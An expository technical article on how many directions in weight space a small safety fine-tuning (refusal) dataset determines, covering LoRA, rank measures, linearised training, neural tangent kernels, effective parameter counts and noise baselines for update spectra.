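# How many directions in weight space a small safety fine-tuning dataset determines

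## What it means for data to determine a direction in weight space

A large language model predicts the next piece of a text using its weights, which are numbers set by training. Even a small model can have several billion of them. Safety fine-tuning trains the model further on examples of the safe behaviour its developers want, most often refusals of harmful requests. The dataset may hold only a few hundred examples, too few to determine billions of weights. The rest depends mainly on the weights the model started with and the training procedure. Researchers have tried to measure how much of the change in the weights the data determine. Their counts range from one to several thousand, largely because they are counting different things.

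### What a safety dataset contains

Each example pairs a request with the reply the model should learn to give. For *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) built one of the first public sets of this kind. They started from 2,000 questions that testers had written to provoke harmful answers, and used OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo to rewrite each question as an instruction and write a safe reply. One request is "Write a step-by-step guide to breaking into a house." Its target reply is an apology, a statement that the model cannot give information that goes against the law, and an offer of help with something legal.

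They mixed between 100 and 2,000 of these pairs into 20,000 ordinary instructions and trained models of 7 and 13 billion weights on the mixture. As few as 100 pairs made harmful answers less common, and 500 to 1,000 reduced them substantially. Later, *Think Before Refusal* (2025) used 200 harmful requests among 1,800 ordinary ones, and *Refuse without Refusal* (Kim and Kim, 2026) used 256 among 1,024.

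In the extreme case, the dataset is a single question and answer. Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Safety at One Shot*, took models that already refused harmful requests and damaged that behaviour by fine-tuning them on harmful answers. They then restored it by fine-tuning on one question about bypassing security checks, paired with a two-sentence refusal. The models had learned to refuse before the damage, so the result does not show that one example could teach refusal to a model that had never learned it.

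### What training does to a weight matrix

Most of a model's weights sit in matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. Multiplying a weight matrix W by a list of numbers x produces another list, Wx. A common size is 4096 by 4096, so x and Wx each contain 4,096 numbers and W contains 16,777,216 weights. A model has dozens of layers, each with several such matrices and some simple non-linear operations between them.

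In one step of fine-tuning, the training program runs a request and the beginning of its target reply through the model and reads off the probability that the model gives to the next token (a word or part of a word) of that reply. The loss is the negative logarithm of these probabilities, added up over the reply, so it is low when the model would have produced the target on its own. Calculus then supplies the gradient, which records for every weight how fast the loss would rise if that weight grew. The step subtracts a small multiple of the gradient:

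W ← W − η · (gradient of the loss with respect to W)

The multiplier η is the learning rate. Zhang and colleagues set it to 0.00002 and trained on their single example ten times. Common optimisers rescale the gradient before subtracting it, but the principle is the same.

The update is the weights after fine-tuning minus the weights before, written ΔW for one matrix and Δθ for the whole model. Full fine-tuning can change every weight, so Δθ has one entry per weight. Weight space has one axis for each weight, and Δθ is a vector in it. The vector's direction describes which weights rise, which fall, and how large the changes are relative to one another.

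### Singular values and rank, two by two

A matrix with two rows and two columns has four weights, so its weight space has four axes. Suppose fine-tuning adds an update with rows (1, 2) and (2, 4). For an input (x₁, x₂), this update adds (x₁ + 2x₂) times (1, 2) to the output, so the change always lies along (1, 2) and only its size and sign depend on the input.

Any matrix is a sum of pieces like this one. Each piece measures how much of one pattern is in the input, multiplies that amount by a non-negative number called a singular value, and outputs the result along one pattern. The rank is the number of nonzero singular values. Here the singular values are 5 and 0, so this update has rank 1.

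If the last entry changes from 4 to 4.1, the singular values become roughly 5.08 and 0.02. The rank rises to 2, the maximum for a matrix of this size, although the update does almost exactly what it did before. Stable rank, the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value, stays barely above 1.

Real updates have a roughly similar shape on a larger scale, with a much heavier tail. Altaf (2026), in *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*, fine-tuned a model with half a billion weights on 10,000 general instructions. About 97% of the update's singular values exceeded one hundredth of the largest, so the update looks close to full rank. But the top direction alone held 4.2% of the sum of squared singular values, compared with 0.6% for pure noise.

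The rank of a weight update is the number of independent input-to-output channels in it, not the number of directions in weight space. For example, the update matrix with rows (1, 0) and (0, 1) has rank 2, but it defines a single direction in the four-dimensional space of its weights.

The first update also shows how data can leave a direction in weight space undetermined. It adds nothing to the output for the input (2, −1), because 2 − 2 = 0. If every training input were a multiple of (2, −1), training could add any amount of this update without changing any output on the training set. The data would not constrain that direction, which would belong to what mathematicians call the null space. But the same update shifts the output for the input (1, 2) by (5, 10), so two models could agree on every training example and still differ by any amount on a new input.

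### LoRA

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a fine-tuning method that fixes the maximum rank of the weight update in advance. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) proposed it in *LoRA* to save memory. The original matrix W stays frozen, and training adjusts two thin matrices, B with r columns and A with r rows. Their product is the update, ΔW = BA, so its rank cannot exceed r. B starts at zero, so the model begins training unchanged.

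*Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives the number of trainable parameters in a rank-r update to a weight matrix as r times the sum of the matrix's input and output widths, whereas full fine-tuning has the product of the two widths. For a 4096-by-4096 matrix, a rank-1 update has 4,096 + 4,096 = 8,192 trainable parameters, compared with 16.8 million for full fine-tuning. Hu and colleagues reported that a rank of one or two could be enough on GPT-3, where the full rank was 12,288.

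Rank-1 LoRA limits the rank of an update but leaves training to find its direction, so a successful run does not show that the task lies in a small, fixed subspace of weight space. Rank-1 matrices do not themselves form a subspace, since the sum of two usually has rank 2. Any matrix can be written as a sum of rank-1 matrices, so together the possible updates span all 16.8 million dimensions.

The limit also applies to each matrix separately. Bianchi and colleagues used LoRA at rank 4 on two matrices in every layer. Their 7-billion-weight model has 32 layers of width 4096, so this gives about 2.1 million trainable parameters, more than a thousand per safety example even in their largest set.

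### Directions in weights and directions in activations

Papers on safety training also discuss directions in activation space, and often switch between these and directions in weight space without noting the change. An activation is the list of numbers that each layer passes to the next as the model processes an input. It varies with the prompt, and in a model of width 4096 it has 4,096 entries. Activation space therefore has thousands of dimensions, while weight space has billions.

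The simplest way to use a direction in activation space is steering, in which an experimenter adds a fixed vector v, at a chosen strength α, to the activation h as the model runs:

h′ = h + αv

The weights stay as they were, and the shift is the same for every input. A fixed weight update ΔW instead causes a shift, ΔWx, that varies with the input x. In the two-by-two case, that shift was (5, 10) for one input and zero for another.

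Small weight changes and activation shifts can have similar effects. Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, compared the two inside the feed-forward block, the part of each layer that transforms every position in the text separately. To first order, shifting the block's input has effects of the same form as slightly changing its weights, except for one term that comes from changing the block's last matrix. Matching that term requires a shift after the block. They also showed, in a simplified model of a block, that each method can express functions the other cannot.

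Kunda, Kurz and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order Steering*, turned LoRA updates into steering vectors. The shift they computed depended on the input, so they averaged it over a sample of inputs to obtain one vector. Their upper bound on the averaging error grows with the square of the distance between the two most dissimilar inputs in the sample. A vector may therefore approximate an update well on similar prompts but badly on varied ones.

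Counts of directions do not carry over between activation space and weight space either. A rank-1 update that writes along one activation direction v also needs an input pattern to respond to. A 4096-wide matrix allows 4,096 independent patterns, each giving a different direction in weight space. Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, cite evidence from both spaces together as grounds for expecting low-rank safety training to work. The inference is partly reasonable, because if one activation direction produces refusal, a rank-1 update can write to it. But safety depends just as much on which requests trigger refusal, and the activation direction alone does not determine that. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, tested each space separately for a set of directions specific to safety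 and found none in either.

### Five meanings of "how many directions"

A few hundred examples act on billions of weights, and the resulting model has to behave safely on requests that aren't in the examples. Small differences in the examples can change how it responds to those requests. Bianchi and colleagues found that models trained on harmful questions ("How do I break into a house?") complied with harmful instructions more often than models trained on the same requests phrased as instructions. Kim and Kim trained a model of 8 billion weights on ordinary refusals, and it refused to explain how to blow up either a house or a balloon. When they used the same harmful requests but cut the stock refusal sentence from the training replies, keeping the explanation of the danger, the model still refused the house request but gave directions for the balloon.

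Asking how many directions such a dataset determines can mean asking for any of these:

1. Constraints from the data: the number of independent directions in weight space along which a small move changes the model's outputs on the training examples.
2. Rank of the update: the number of independent input-to-output channels in the change that training made to a matrix, counted outright or weighted by strength, as in stable rank.
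3. Intrinsic dimension: the smallest number of adjustable coordinates with which training reaches a set share, usually 90%, of the performance of full fine-tuning.
4. Bits: the amount of information that the dataset can supply about what the weights should be.
5. A subspace specific to safety: the number of directions, if there are any, that change safe behaviour and leave the model's other abilities alone.

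Full fine-tuning can change a model's weights in many more directions than are needed to make it safe. Xue and Mirzasoleiman found that full fine-tuning on refusals gave a 14-billion-weight reasoning model updates with a stable rank of about 40 to 100 in most layers, while LoRA at rank 1 made the model about as safe. That rank is for each matrix, however. They applied LoRA to three matrices in each of 48 layers, so "rank 1" here means 144 separate rank-1 changes.

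Papers also use "intrinsic dimension" to mean different things. Xue and Mirzasoleiman define it by the formula for stable rank. Zhang and colleagues use it for the number of leading singular directions of a safety example's gradient that they had to add back to a damaged model to restore its refusals. They put this number below 20. They take those directions from each matrix separately, and Llama-2-7B, one of the models they studied, has 224 matrices of the kind they analysed.

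## How many constraints a set of examples places on the weights

When fine-tuning changes the weights only slightly, the model's outputs change almost in proportion to the update. The data then constrain the weights through linear equations. The number of equations depends on the number of examples and outputs, not on the size of the model.

### The linearised model

Take one output of the model, such as a refusal score that is high when the model is likely to refuse. Write f(x; θ) for its value on the input x when the weights are θ. Close to the starting weights θ₀,

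f(x; θ₀ + Δθ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x) · Δθ

Here ∇f(x) is the gradient of the output, not of the loss, with one entry per weight. The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the products. In the linearised model, this formula is exact and the gradients stay fixed at their θ₀ values throughout training.

With K outputs per example, N examples supply NK gradients. Stacked as rows, they form a matrix called the Jacobian, J, which has one column for each weight. An update fits the data if

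J Δθ = y − f₀

where y lists the target outputs and f₀ lists the outputs before training. The number of constrained directions is the number of independent rows of J, which is at most NK and is lower if some gradients are combinations of others. The updates for which J Δθ = 0 make up the null space. For a model with 7 billion weights, 300 examples and one refusal score per example, the null space has at least 6,999,999,700 dimensions.

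Plain gradient descent never moves into the null space. If the loss is half the squared error, its gradient is the sum over the examples of each error times that example's ∇f(x). Every step is therefore a linear combination of the rows of J, and so is the total update. *Direction Matters* (2020) shows this for linear regression, and concludes that descent ends at the solution closest to the starting weights among those that fit the examples.

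The reason is Pythagoras' theorem. Any other update that fits the data equals the one gradient descent finds plus some vector n from the null space. Since n is perpendicular to every row of J, the squared length of the other update is the squared length of the first plus the squared length of n, so it is longer. Mathematicians call the shortest fitting update the minimum-norm solution. When the rows are independent it has the formula

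Δθ = Jᵀ(J Jᵀ)⁻¹(y − f₀)

where Jᵀ is J with rows and columns exchanged. Only one fitting update lies in the span of the rows, as *On the Role of Initialization on the Implicit Bias* (2024) notes, so any algorithm that fits the data and stays in that span ends up at the same weights.

### A refusal score with three weights

A model with three weights is small enough to work through by hand. Its refusal score is w·x, where the three features in x indicate whether a request has harmful content, whether it is in English and whether it is in another language. The starting weights are (0, 0, −1), so the model begins neutral in English and inclined to comply in the other language. The target score is 1 for a request it should refuse and 0 for one it should answer. The gradient of the score with respect to w is x, so the linearised model is exact.

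The first training example is a harmful request in English, x = (1, 1, 0), with target 1. Its score starts at 0, so the error is 1. With a learning rate of 0.1, one step of gradient descent adds 0.1 to each of the first two weights, which makes the weights (0.1, 0.1, −1). The score is now 0.2 and the error is 0.8, so the next step adds 0.08 to each. The steps keep shrinking, and the weights converge to (0.5, 0.5, −1).

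This model fits its one example, but it gives equal weight to harmful content and English because the two occurred together. A harmless request in English, (0, 1, 0), therefore scores 0.5, halfway to a refusal.

Suppose the developers add that harmless request to the training set, with target 0. The two examples require w₁ + w₂ = 1 and w₂ = 0, and gradient descent from the same start reaches (1, 0, −1). The update is (1, 0, 0), which equals the first example's feature vector minus the second's, so it lies in the span of the two vectors.

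Now a harmful request arrives in the other language, with features (1, 0, 1). Its score is 1 − 1 = 0, exactly the target for a harmless request. The third weight never moved, because the third feature was zero in both examples. The data fix the first two weights and leave the third free, so other weights fit just as well:

| Weights | Harmful, English | Harmless, English | Harmful, other language | Harmless, other language | Distance from start |
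|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, −1) | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 1.00 |
| (1, 0, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1.41 |
| (1, 0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 2.24 |
| (1, 0, −3) | 1 | 0 | −2 | −3 | 2.24 |

The weights (1, 0, 0) give the right score on all four requests. With (1, 0, 1) the model refuses every request in the other language, and with (1, 0, −3) it complies with those requests even more readily than before training. Nothing in the training set distinguishes these models. Gradient descent reaches the first row because it is closest to the starting weights. If training had started at (0, 0, 0), the same two examples would have led to (1, 0, 0).

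With only the first example, the harmful request in the other language scores 0.5 − 1 = −0.5. Adding the harmless English example still helps, raising the score to 0. It does this by moving weight from English to harmful content, a feature the new request shares.

### The rule for new inputs

For any input, in training or not, the change in the output is the input's gradient times the update:

change in f(x) = ∇f(x) · Δθ

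After gradient descent, Δθ is a weighted sum of the training gradients, with some coefficient αᵢ for each example. The rule then becomes

change in f(x) = Σ αᵢ k(x, xᵢ), where k(x, xᵢ) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(xᵢ)

The function k is the neural tangent kernel. It is large when the model's outputs on two inputs depend on the same weights in the same way, whether or not the inputs look alike. In the three-weight model, the harmful example has coefficient 1 and the harmless one has coefficient −1. The harmful request in the other language has kernel value 1 with the harmful example and 0 with the harmless one, so its score rises by 1, from −1 to 0.

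The gradient for any new request splits into a part in the span of the training gradients and a part in the null space. Only the first part contributes to the change in the request's score, so its size determines how far the safety data covers that request. For the request (1, 0, 1), the parts are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1). A harmless request in the other language, (0, 0, 1), lies wholly in the null space, so its score stays at −1 however long training lasts.

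In a language model the rule has the same form but many more outputs. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), a paper on models that refuse harmless requests, uses it to track how one training step on a prompt changes the model's answer to another prompt. For a vocabulary of V tokens, k becomes a V-by-V matrix. Computing it directly means multiplying two matrices that each have one dimension equal to the number of weights, which is infeasible for a model with 7 billion weights. The paper's analysis covers only the first token of the reply.

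### Low-rank updates that fit the same data

The null space is so large that it contains room to simplify an update without spoiling its fit. Jang, Lee and Ryu (2024), in *LoRA Training in the NTK Regime has No Spurious Local Minima*, turned this into a theorem about rank. "NTK regime" is their term for training in which the linearised model is accurate. If the training loss has a minimum in that model, some update reaches it with a rank r that satisfies

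r(r + 1)/2 ≤ KN

With one output per example, r is at most 13 for 100 examples and at most 44 for 1,000. This limit grows roughly as the square root of the number of examples and holds for every trained matrix at once.

Jang and colleagues prove this by counting dimensions. They place the update inside a larger symmetric matrix of rank r. The symmetric matrices that use only the same r dimensions form a space of r(r + 1)/2 dimensions, while the data impose KN equations. If r(r + 1)/2 is greater than KN, the space contains a direction of change that alters no training output. Moving the matrix far enough in that direction lowers its rank by at least one and keeps the loss at its minimum. This step can be repeated until r(r + 1)/2 is at most KN.

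They illustrate the theorem with a two-by-two update whose rows are (w, x) and (y, z). Two examples require x + y = 0 and z = −4. If w is 1, two rank-1 updates satisfy both equations, one with x = 2 and the other with x = −2. A new input whose output depends on x alone would change by 2 under the first update and by −2 under the second. A different set of three examples requires w = 1, z = 4 and x + y = 0. No rank-1 matrix meets these requirements, but rank-2 matrices do, which agrees with the limit for N = 3.

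The theorem shows that a low-rank solution exists, but not that it is the only solution or that training finds it. The minimum-norm solution has the smallest sum of squared entries, not necessarily the lowest rank. A single example's gradient for one matrix can have a rank as high as the number of tokens in the text. The theorem therefore does not limit the ranks that researchers measure after full fine-tuning.

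The examples also leave most of a low-rank update undetermined. A rank-13 update to a 4096-by-4096 matrix has 13 × (4,096 + 4,096 − 13) = 106,327 independent parameters, and one hundred examples with one output each give 100 equations for them.

A second theorem in the same paper shows that if r(r + 1)/2 is greater than KN, then for almost every small random perturbation of the loss, every local minimum is a global one, so LoRA has no worse minimum to get stuck in. Jang and colleagues tested this on a linearised version of RoBERTa-base, a language model with 125 million weights, using 32 examples and two outputs, for which the theorem requires a rank of 11 or more. LoRA and full fine-tuning reached the same training loss on six language tasks, though lower ranks took longer. The two methods may still have reached different weights, since every update that fits the data has the same loss.

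### What counts as an output

Everything above depends on K, the number of outputs per example. For a classifier, K is the number of classes. A language model produces a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary at every position of the reply. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens and a reply of 50 tokens, K is 6.4 million.

On that count, 300 examples could constrain as many as 1.92 billion directions, over a quarter of the dimensions in a 7-billion-weight model. The earlier figure of 300 came from counting only whether the model refuses. The Jang–Lee–Ryu limit also loosens. With 100 examples and one reply token each, KN is 12.8 million and r can be as high as 5,059, which is more than the full rank of a 4096-wide matrix.

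For safety training, counting one output per example gives too low a number because it ignores the wording of the reply, while counting every logit gives too high a number because it includes tens of thousands of tokens that have almost no chance of appearing and almost no effect on the loss. The right count also depends on what the developers want to control. If they care only that the model refuses, they can leave out the logits that separate "I'm sorry" from "I apologise", although training adjusts those logits too.

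### Counting directions by degree

Part of the difficulty is that a yes-or-no count treats a direction that barely affects the training outputs the same as one that changes them greatly. The physicist David MacKay proposed a graded count in 1992, the effective number of parameters. It uses the curvature of the loss, which measures how fast the loss rises when the weights move along a direction. The matrix of second derivatives of the loss, called the Hessian, has a set of perpendicular directions, its eigenvectors, each with its own curvature λ, its eigenvalue. The effective number of parameters is

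γ = Σ λ/(λ + α)

where α is the strength of a pull towards the starting weights.

To see where each term comes from, let u be the distance the weights move along one eigenvector, and let u* be the distance they would move without the pull. The loss plus the pull is ½λ(u − u*)² + ½αu², which is lowest at u = u* × λ/(λ + α). Each term is therefore the fraction of u* that the weights move despite the pull. It is close to 1 for a direction that the data determine firmly and close to 0 for one they barely affect.

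Suppose the curvatures are 100, 10, 1 and 0.01, and α is 1. The terms are then 0.99, 0.91, 0.50 and 0.01, and they sum to 2.4. A yes-or-no count would give 4. The sum falls to 0.6 if α is 100 and rises to 3.9 if α is 0.001, so an effective number means little without the value of α.

Stopping training early has a similar effect to the pull. After t steps with learning rate η, gradient descent has covered a fraction 1 − (1 − ηλ)ᵗ of the distance to the minimum along each eigenvector. For the same four curvatures, 100 steps at a rate of 0.01 cover all of the distance along the first eigenvector, nearly all along the second, 63% along the third and 1% along the fourth. These fractions sum to about 2.6. A short fine-tuning run therefore leaves the weights close to their starting values along weakly constrained directions, even if longer training on the same data would eventually move them.

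In the linearised model, the graded count cannot exceed the number of constraints. *Scalable Bayesian Inference in the Era of Deep Learning* (2024) puts it between zero and the number of examples times the number of outputs, or the number of weights if that is smaller. The count falls when many inputs have similar gradients. *Rethinking Parameter Counting in Deep Models* (2020) applies the same quantity to whole networks, where training typically produces a few large eigenvalues and leaves the rest near zero.

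Measurements on language models also show very uneven constraints. Kowsher and Chen (2026), in *Where You Backpropagate Matters*, studied the gradients of outputs at single token positions in three models, the largest with 8 billion weights. They divided the sum of the kernel's eigenvalues by the largest eigenvalue, and describe the result as the number of gradient directions that carry signal. It was between 1.5 and 5.2 for every position and dataset size they tried. But in RoBERTa-base, with 500 examples, 95% of the sum was spread over between 215 and 340 directions.

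Both figures are correct, and they differ because of a long tail of weaker directions. Dividing the sum of the eigenvalues by the largest one nearly ignores that tail. For eigenvalues of 100, 10, 1 and 0.01, this ratio is 1.1, while MacKay's count with α = 1 is 2.4. A low ratio means that one direction dominates, but the data may still determine others.

In *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026) computed kernels from 32 examples for RoBERTa-base with LoRA and found that the smallest eigenvalue was almost always close to zero. Some combination of the 32 examples therefore placed almost no constraint on the weights, so there were fewer firm constraints than examples.

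### When updates are large

The linearised model becomes less accurate as updates grow. Suppose a score is the product of two weights, a × b, as happens whenever one layer feeds into another, and both weights start at 1. The gradient is (1, 1). To raise the score from 1 to 1.2, the linearised model adds 0.1 to each weight, and the true score becomes 1.21. To raise it to 5, the linearised model adds 2 to each, and the true score becomes 9.

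Moving along the null space also leaves the score unchanged only to first order. In the same example, the null space is the direction (1, −1), and adding s(1, −1) to the weights gives a score of (1 + s)(1 − s) = 1 − s². At s = 0.1 the score falls by only 0.01, but at s = 1 it falls to 0. The weights that keep the score at 1 form a curve, and the null space is the direction of the tangent to that curve at the starting weights.

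As the weights move, the gradients change, so later steps can point outside the original span. The total update may then use more than NK directions, and a weight that stays fixed in the linearised model can move. The minimum-norm result also weakens. *How Does the ReLU Activation Affect the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent* (2026) proves that for a common type of simple network on sufficiently high-dimensional data, gradient descent ends near, but not exactly at, the minimum-norm solution.

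### Adam and weight decay

Developers usually fine-tune language models with the Adam optimiser rather than plain gradient descent. Adam divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of that gradient's typical size. Early in training, this leaves little more than the gradient's sign, so every weight moves by about the same amount.

That can matter a great deal for weights whose features are close to zero in the data. Suppose the earlier model, with starting weights (0, 0, −1), is trained on a harmful English request that contains a trace of the other language, so that the request's features are (1, 1, 0.001). Gradient descent still ends near (0.5, 0.5, −1). An optimiser that uses only signs moves all three weights equally and ends near (0.5, 0.5, −0.5), which raises the score of the harmful request in the other language from −0.5 to 0. If the trace had been −0.001, the third weight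 would have fallen to about −1.5 and that score to −1, so the sign of a negligible feature can change how the model behaves throughout the other language.

*The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (2026) shows that rotating the axes of weight space changes which solution Adam reaches, although it does not change the loss or the path of gradient descent. *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry* (2018) makes the broader point that changing the algorithm, or even its settings, can change which solution training finds among those that fit the data. With Adam, the data still impose the same number of equations, but the minimum-norm formula no longer gives the update.

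Weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, also moves weights that the data don't constrain. In the three-weight model, it would pull the third weight from −1 towards 0. This happens to make the model safer, but it would have weakened refusals if the weight had started at +1. The effect is tiny in a short run: with a learning rate of 0.00002 and a decay setting of 0.01, a thousand steps shrink a weight by about 0.02%. A pull towards the starting weights instead keeps gradient descent inside the span, because it acts along the accumulated update.

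Noise in the weight updates matters more over long training runs. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained small models on an artificial grammar, then fine-tuned them on sentences that used only some of its rules. The models soon stopped producing the deleted rules but could still interpret them. They lost that ability only after far more training, as noise in Adam's updates built up.

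The timing of the later decay fits a random walk. A steady push covers a given distance in a number of steps proportional to 1/η, whereas random steps of size η need a number proportional to 1/η². Luo and colleagues found that the number of steps scaled as 1/η for the change in behaviour and as 1/η² for the later decay. Weight decay made this later decay happen sooner, and a pull towards the starting weights delayed or prevented it.

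### Cross-entropy sets inequalities

So far each example has had an exact target score, but the usual fine-tuning loss, cross-entropy, has no such target. If the probability of refusal is 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ) for a score s, raising s on a harmful request always lowers the loss. The model answers the two English examples correctly when w₁ + w₂ > 0 and w₂ < 0. The weights that satisfy these inequalities fill a wedge of three-dimensional space instead of a line. Inside the wedge, a small move in any direction leaves both answers correct.

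Gradient descent still changes the weights only within the span of the gradients, so the third weight remains at −1, but the other two no longer converge. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2017) proves that on data like these the weights grow without limit, while their direction approaches the one that separates the two classes by the widest margin. It also gives an example in which Adam does not approach that direction.

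For the two English requests, the widest-margin direction is (2, −1, 0). The weight on harmful content therefore keeps growing, and once it passes 1, the harmful request in the other language gets a positive score and a refusal becomes more likely than not. With exact targets, that request's score stayed at 0 however long training lasted. Under cross-entropy, training length affects the model's behavior on requests outside the data, even when its answers to the training requests are already correct.

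With cross-entropy loss, the graded count also changes during training. For a two-way choice, an example's curvature is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability of the target answer. This factor is 0.25 when p is 0.5 and about 0.01 when p is 0.99. An example constrains the weights very little if the model already gives the target answer confidently, so 300 refusal examples may add much less to the count when the model already refuses nearly all of the prompts.

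### Tests of linearity in language models

Whether these counts apply to real fine-tuning is an empirical question. In *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022) ran the first broad test on language models. They required each step to change the outputs in proportion to the change in weights, which is easy to satisfy with small steps. They also required the gradients to stay roughly as they were before training, which allows one set of gradients to describe the whole run.

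Malladi and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-base on 14 classification tasks, with 16 or 64 examples per class, and phrased each task as filling in a missing word. Eight tasks consistently met both conditions. The researchers set a fairly low threshold by hand, requiring the linearised model to recover at least half of the improvement from fine-tuning.

The failures included sorting questions by type, where the prompt was a bare colon, and tasks in which the missing word made the sentence ungrammatical. Malladi and colleagues proved that, in very wide networks, fine-tuning becomes linear when the model can nearly do the task already, because the weights then need to change very little. This suggests that strengthening refusals in a model that already refuses is closer to linear than teaching refusal from scratch, although none of the 14 tasks involved refusals.

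In later work on larger models, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation*, tracked the kernels of Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B during LoRA fine-tuning on financial text. The kernels changed in size, but their cosine similarity to the original stayed above 0.99, where 1 means identical up to scale. A similarity of 0.99 still allows a deviation of about 14% in their bound on the error from using the original kernel. And because a few large eigenvalues dominate the cosine, the weakly constrained directions could change a lot without lowering it much.

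Kowsher and Chen found that the weights in every part of LLaMA-3-8B moved by less than 0.011 on average. They use this to justify relying on the starting gradients throughout, but it doesn't measure how much the gradients changed. Zhang, Duan and Zhang (2026), in *Efficient Estimation of Kernel Surrogate Models for Task Attribution*, report errors below 1% for a linear approximation in language models with up to 34 billion weights. However, their language-model tests varied the examples in the prompt, not the weights. They also measured the error relative to the whole output, so it could still be large relative to a small change in the output.

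Developers can make fine-tuning more linear by keeping the weights near their starting values. Rahimi Afzal and colleagues did this with LoRA on RoBERTa-base. On a test of grammatical judgement, a strong pull toward the starting values cut the gap between the fine-tuned and linearised models from 1.47 to 1.06, but accuracy fell from about 80% to 75%. A pull one-fifth as strong cut the gap to 1.12 and left accuracy unchanged. The pattern was less regular on a sentiment task, where weak pulls made the gap larger than no pull did.

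A 2026 survey, *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, concludes that language model fine-tuning appears to happen in a nearly linear regime. Results from Luo and colleagues suggest that a linear approximation fits early training better than late training. They calculated the first step of fine-tuning for each type of rule in a linear model with fixed features. The time their networks took to stop producing deleted rules of a given type was roughly inversely proportional to the size of that step. The networks' internal representations barely changed during this phase, but much longer training altered them, which a model with fixed features cannot describe. If safety fine-tuning follows the same course, counts from the linearised model should be more reliable for short runs than for long ones.

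## What the rank of a weight update shows

In the linearised model, some update of rank 13 or less can fit a hundred examples with one output each. Full fine-tuning usually produces full-rank updates, with hundreds or thousands of nonzero singular values in every matrix. Some researchers conclude from this that fine-tuning makes a diffuse change, while others describe the same kind of update as highly concentrated. They are mostly using different measures of rank, all of which reflect the optimiser as well as the data.

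### Five measures on one spectrum

Almost no singular value is exactly zero after real training, so researchers replace the exact rank with softer measures. Altaf compares five of them. The energy of an update is the sum of its squared singular values, Σσⱼ², which equals the sum of the squared changes to the weights. Here σ₁ is the largest singular value, and pᵢ = σᵢ²/Σσⱼ² is direction i's share of the energy.

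- Threshold count: the number of singular values that are at least a set fraction of σ₁, here one hundredth.
- 90% energy rank: the smallest number of directions whose shares pᵢ add up to 90%.
- Entropy effective rank: exp(−Σ qᵢ log qᵢ), where qᵢ = σᵢ/Σσⱼ is a singular value's share of the plain sum.
- Participation ratio: 1/Σpᵢ².
- Stable rank: 1/p₁.

If n singular values are equal and the rest are zero, every measure gives n except the 90% energy rank, which gives about 0.9n. The measures disagree when the spectrum is uneven. Suppose a matrix has one singular value of 10 and a hundred of 1. The threshold count is 101, because every value exceeds 0.1. The total energy is 100 + 100 = 200, and reaching 90% of it, or 180, takes the top direction and 80 others, so the 90% energy rank is 81. The entropy effective rank is 89. But the participation ratio is 4 and the stable rank is 2, because half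 of the energy lies in one direction.

Small changes in the definitions also change the measured rank. Raising the threshold from 1% to 11% of σ₁ lowers the count from 101 to 1. *Rank-Efficient LoRA via Joint Tangent-Space Optimization under Isotropic Curvature* (Zhu, Du and colleagues, 2026) computes an entropy rank from the squared shares pᵢ, which gives 20 for this matrix instead of 89.

### The noise baseline

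None of these numbers means much without the value for a random matrix of the same shape. If an m-by-n matrix has independent random entries with variance 1, its energy is about mn and its largest singular value is close to √m + √n. Its stable rank is therefore about

mn/(√m + √n)²

For a square matrix this is a quarter of the width, so 4096-by-4096 noise has a stable rank of about 1,024.

As a baseline, Altaf took the difference between two random initialisations of Qwen2.5-0.5B. The table compares this difference with the update from fine-tuning the same model on instructions. Both columns are averages over 168 matrices, given as percentages of the maximum possible rank.

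| Measure | Example above | Instruction update | Noise | Gap to noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold count | 101 | 97.3% | 99.6% | 2% |
| Entropy effective rank | 89 | 81.6% | 92.8% | 12% |
| 90% energy rank | 81 | 54.1% | 71.6% | 25% |
| Participation ratio | 4 | 38.1% | 75.4% | 50% |
| Stable rank | 2 | 9.7% | 43.6% | 78% |

The update's rank is almost the same as that of noise when measured by threshold count, but its stable rank is 4.5 times lower than that of noise. Both results are correct because the strongest directions stand out, while the many weaker ones together hold most of the energy.

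A high count is easy to misread without the noise column. *F-Adapter* (2025) applied the same 1% threshold to a fluid-simulation model with a billion weights and counted at least 240 directions out of 256 in nearly every block. It presents this as confirmation that the update is high-rank, but a random matrix would also have scored close to 256.

However, a stable rank well below that of noise is only weak evidence that an update is special. The pretrained weights of Qwen2.5-0.5B are also far below noise, with a stable rank of 17.8%. Altaf also computed the difference between two released OLMo 2 1B checkpoints that turned out to be unrelated, without even a shared initialisation. That difference had a stable rank of 7.7%, almost the same as the 8.0% for the real fine-tuning update.

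### Matched training runs

Training the same model on different data is a better test of whether the data's content shapes the spectrum. Altaf fine-tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B and SmolLM2-360M separately on instructions, Wikipedia articles, Python code, and Wikipedia articles with the words scrambled. For each model, the runs used the same optimiser settings and made three passes over about the same number of tokens (1.7 to 1.9 million).

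On Qwen, the stable rank was 9.7% for instructions, 9.3% for Wikipedia and 9.4% for code. The data made more difference on SmolLM2, where the stable rank was 3.4% for code, 2.5% for instructions and 2.0% for Wikipedia. Repeating these runs with new seeds and data samples barely changed the values, so the differences on SmolLM2 are real, but the value for instructions fell between those for code and Wikipedia.

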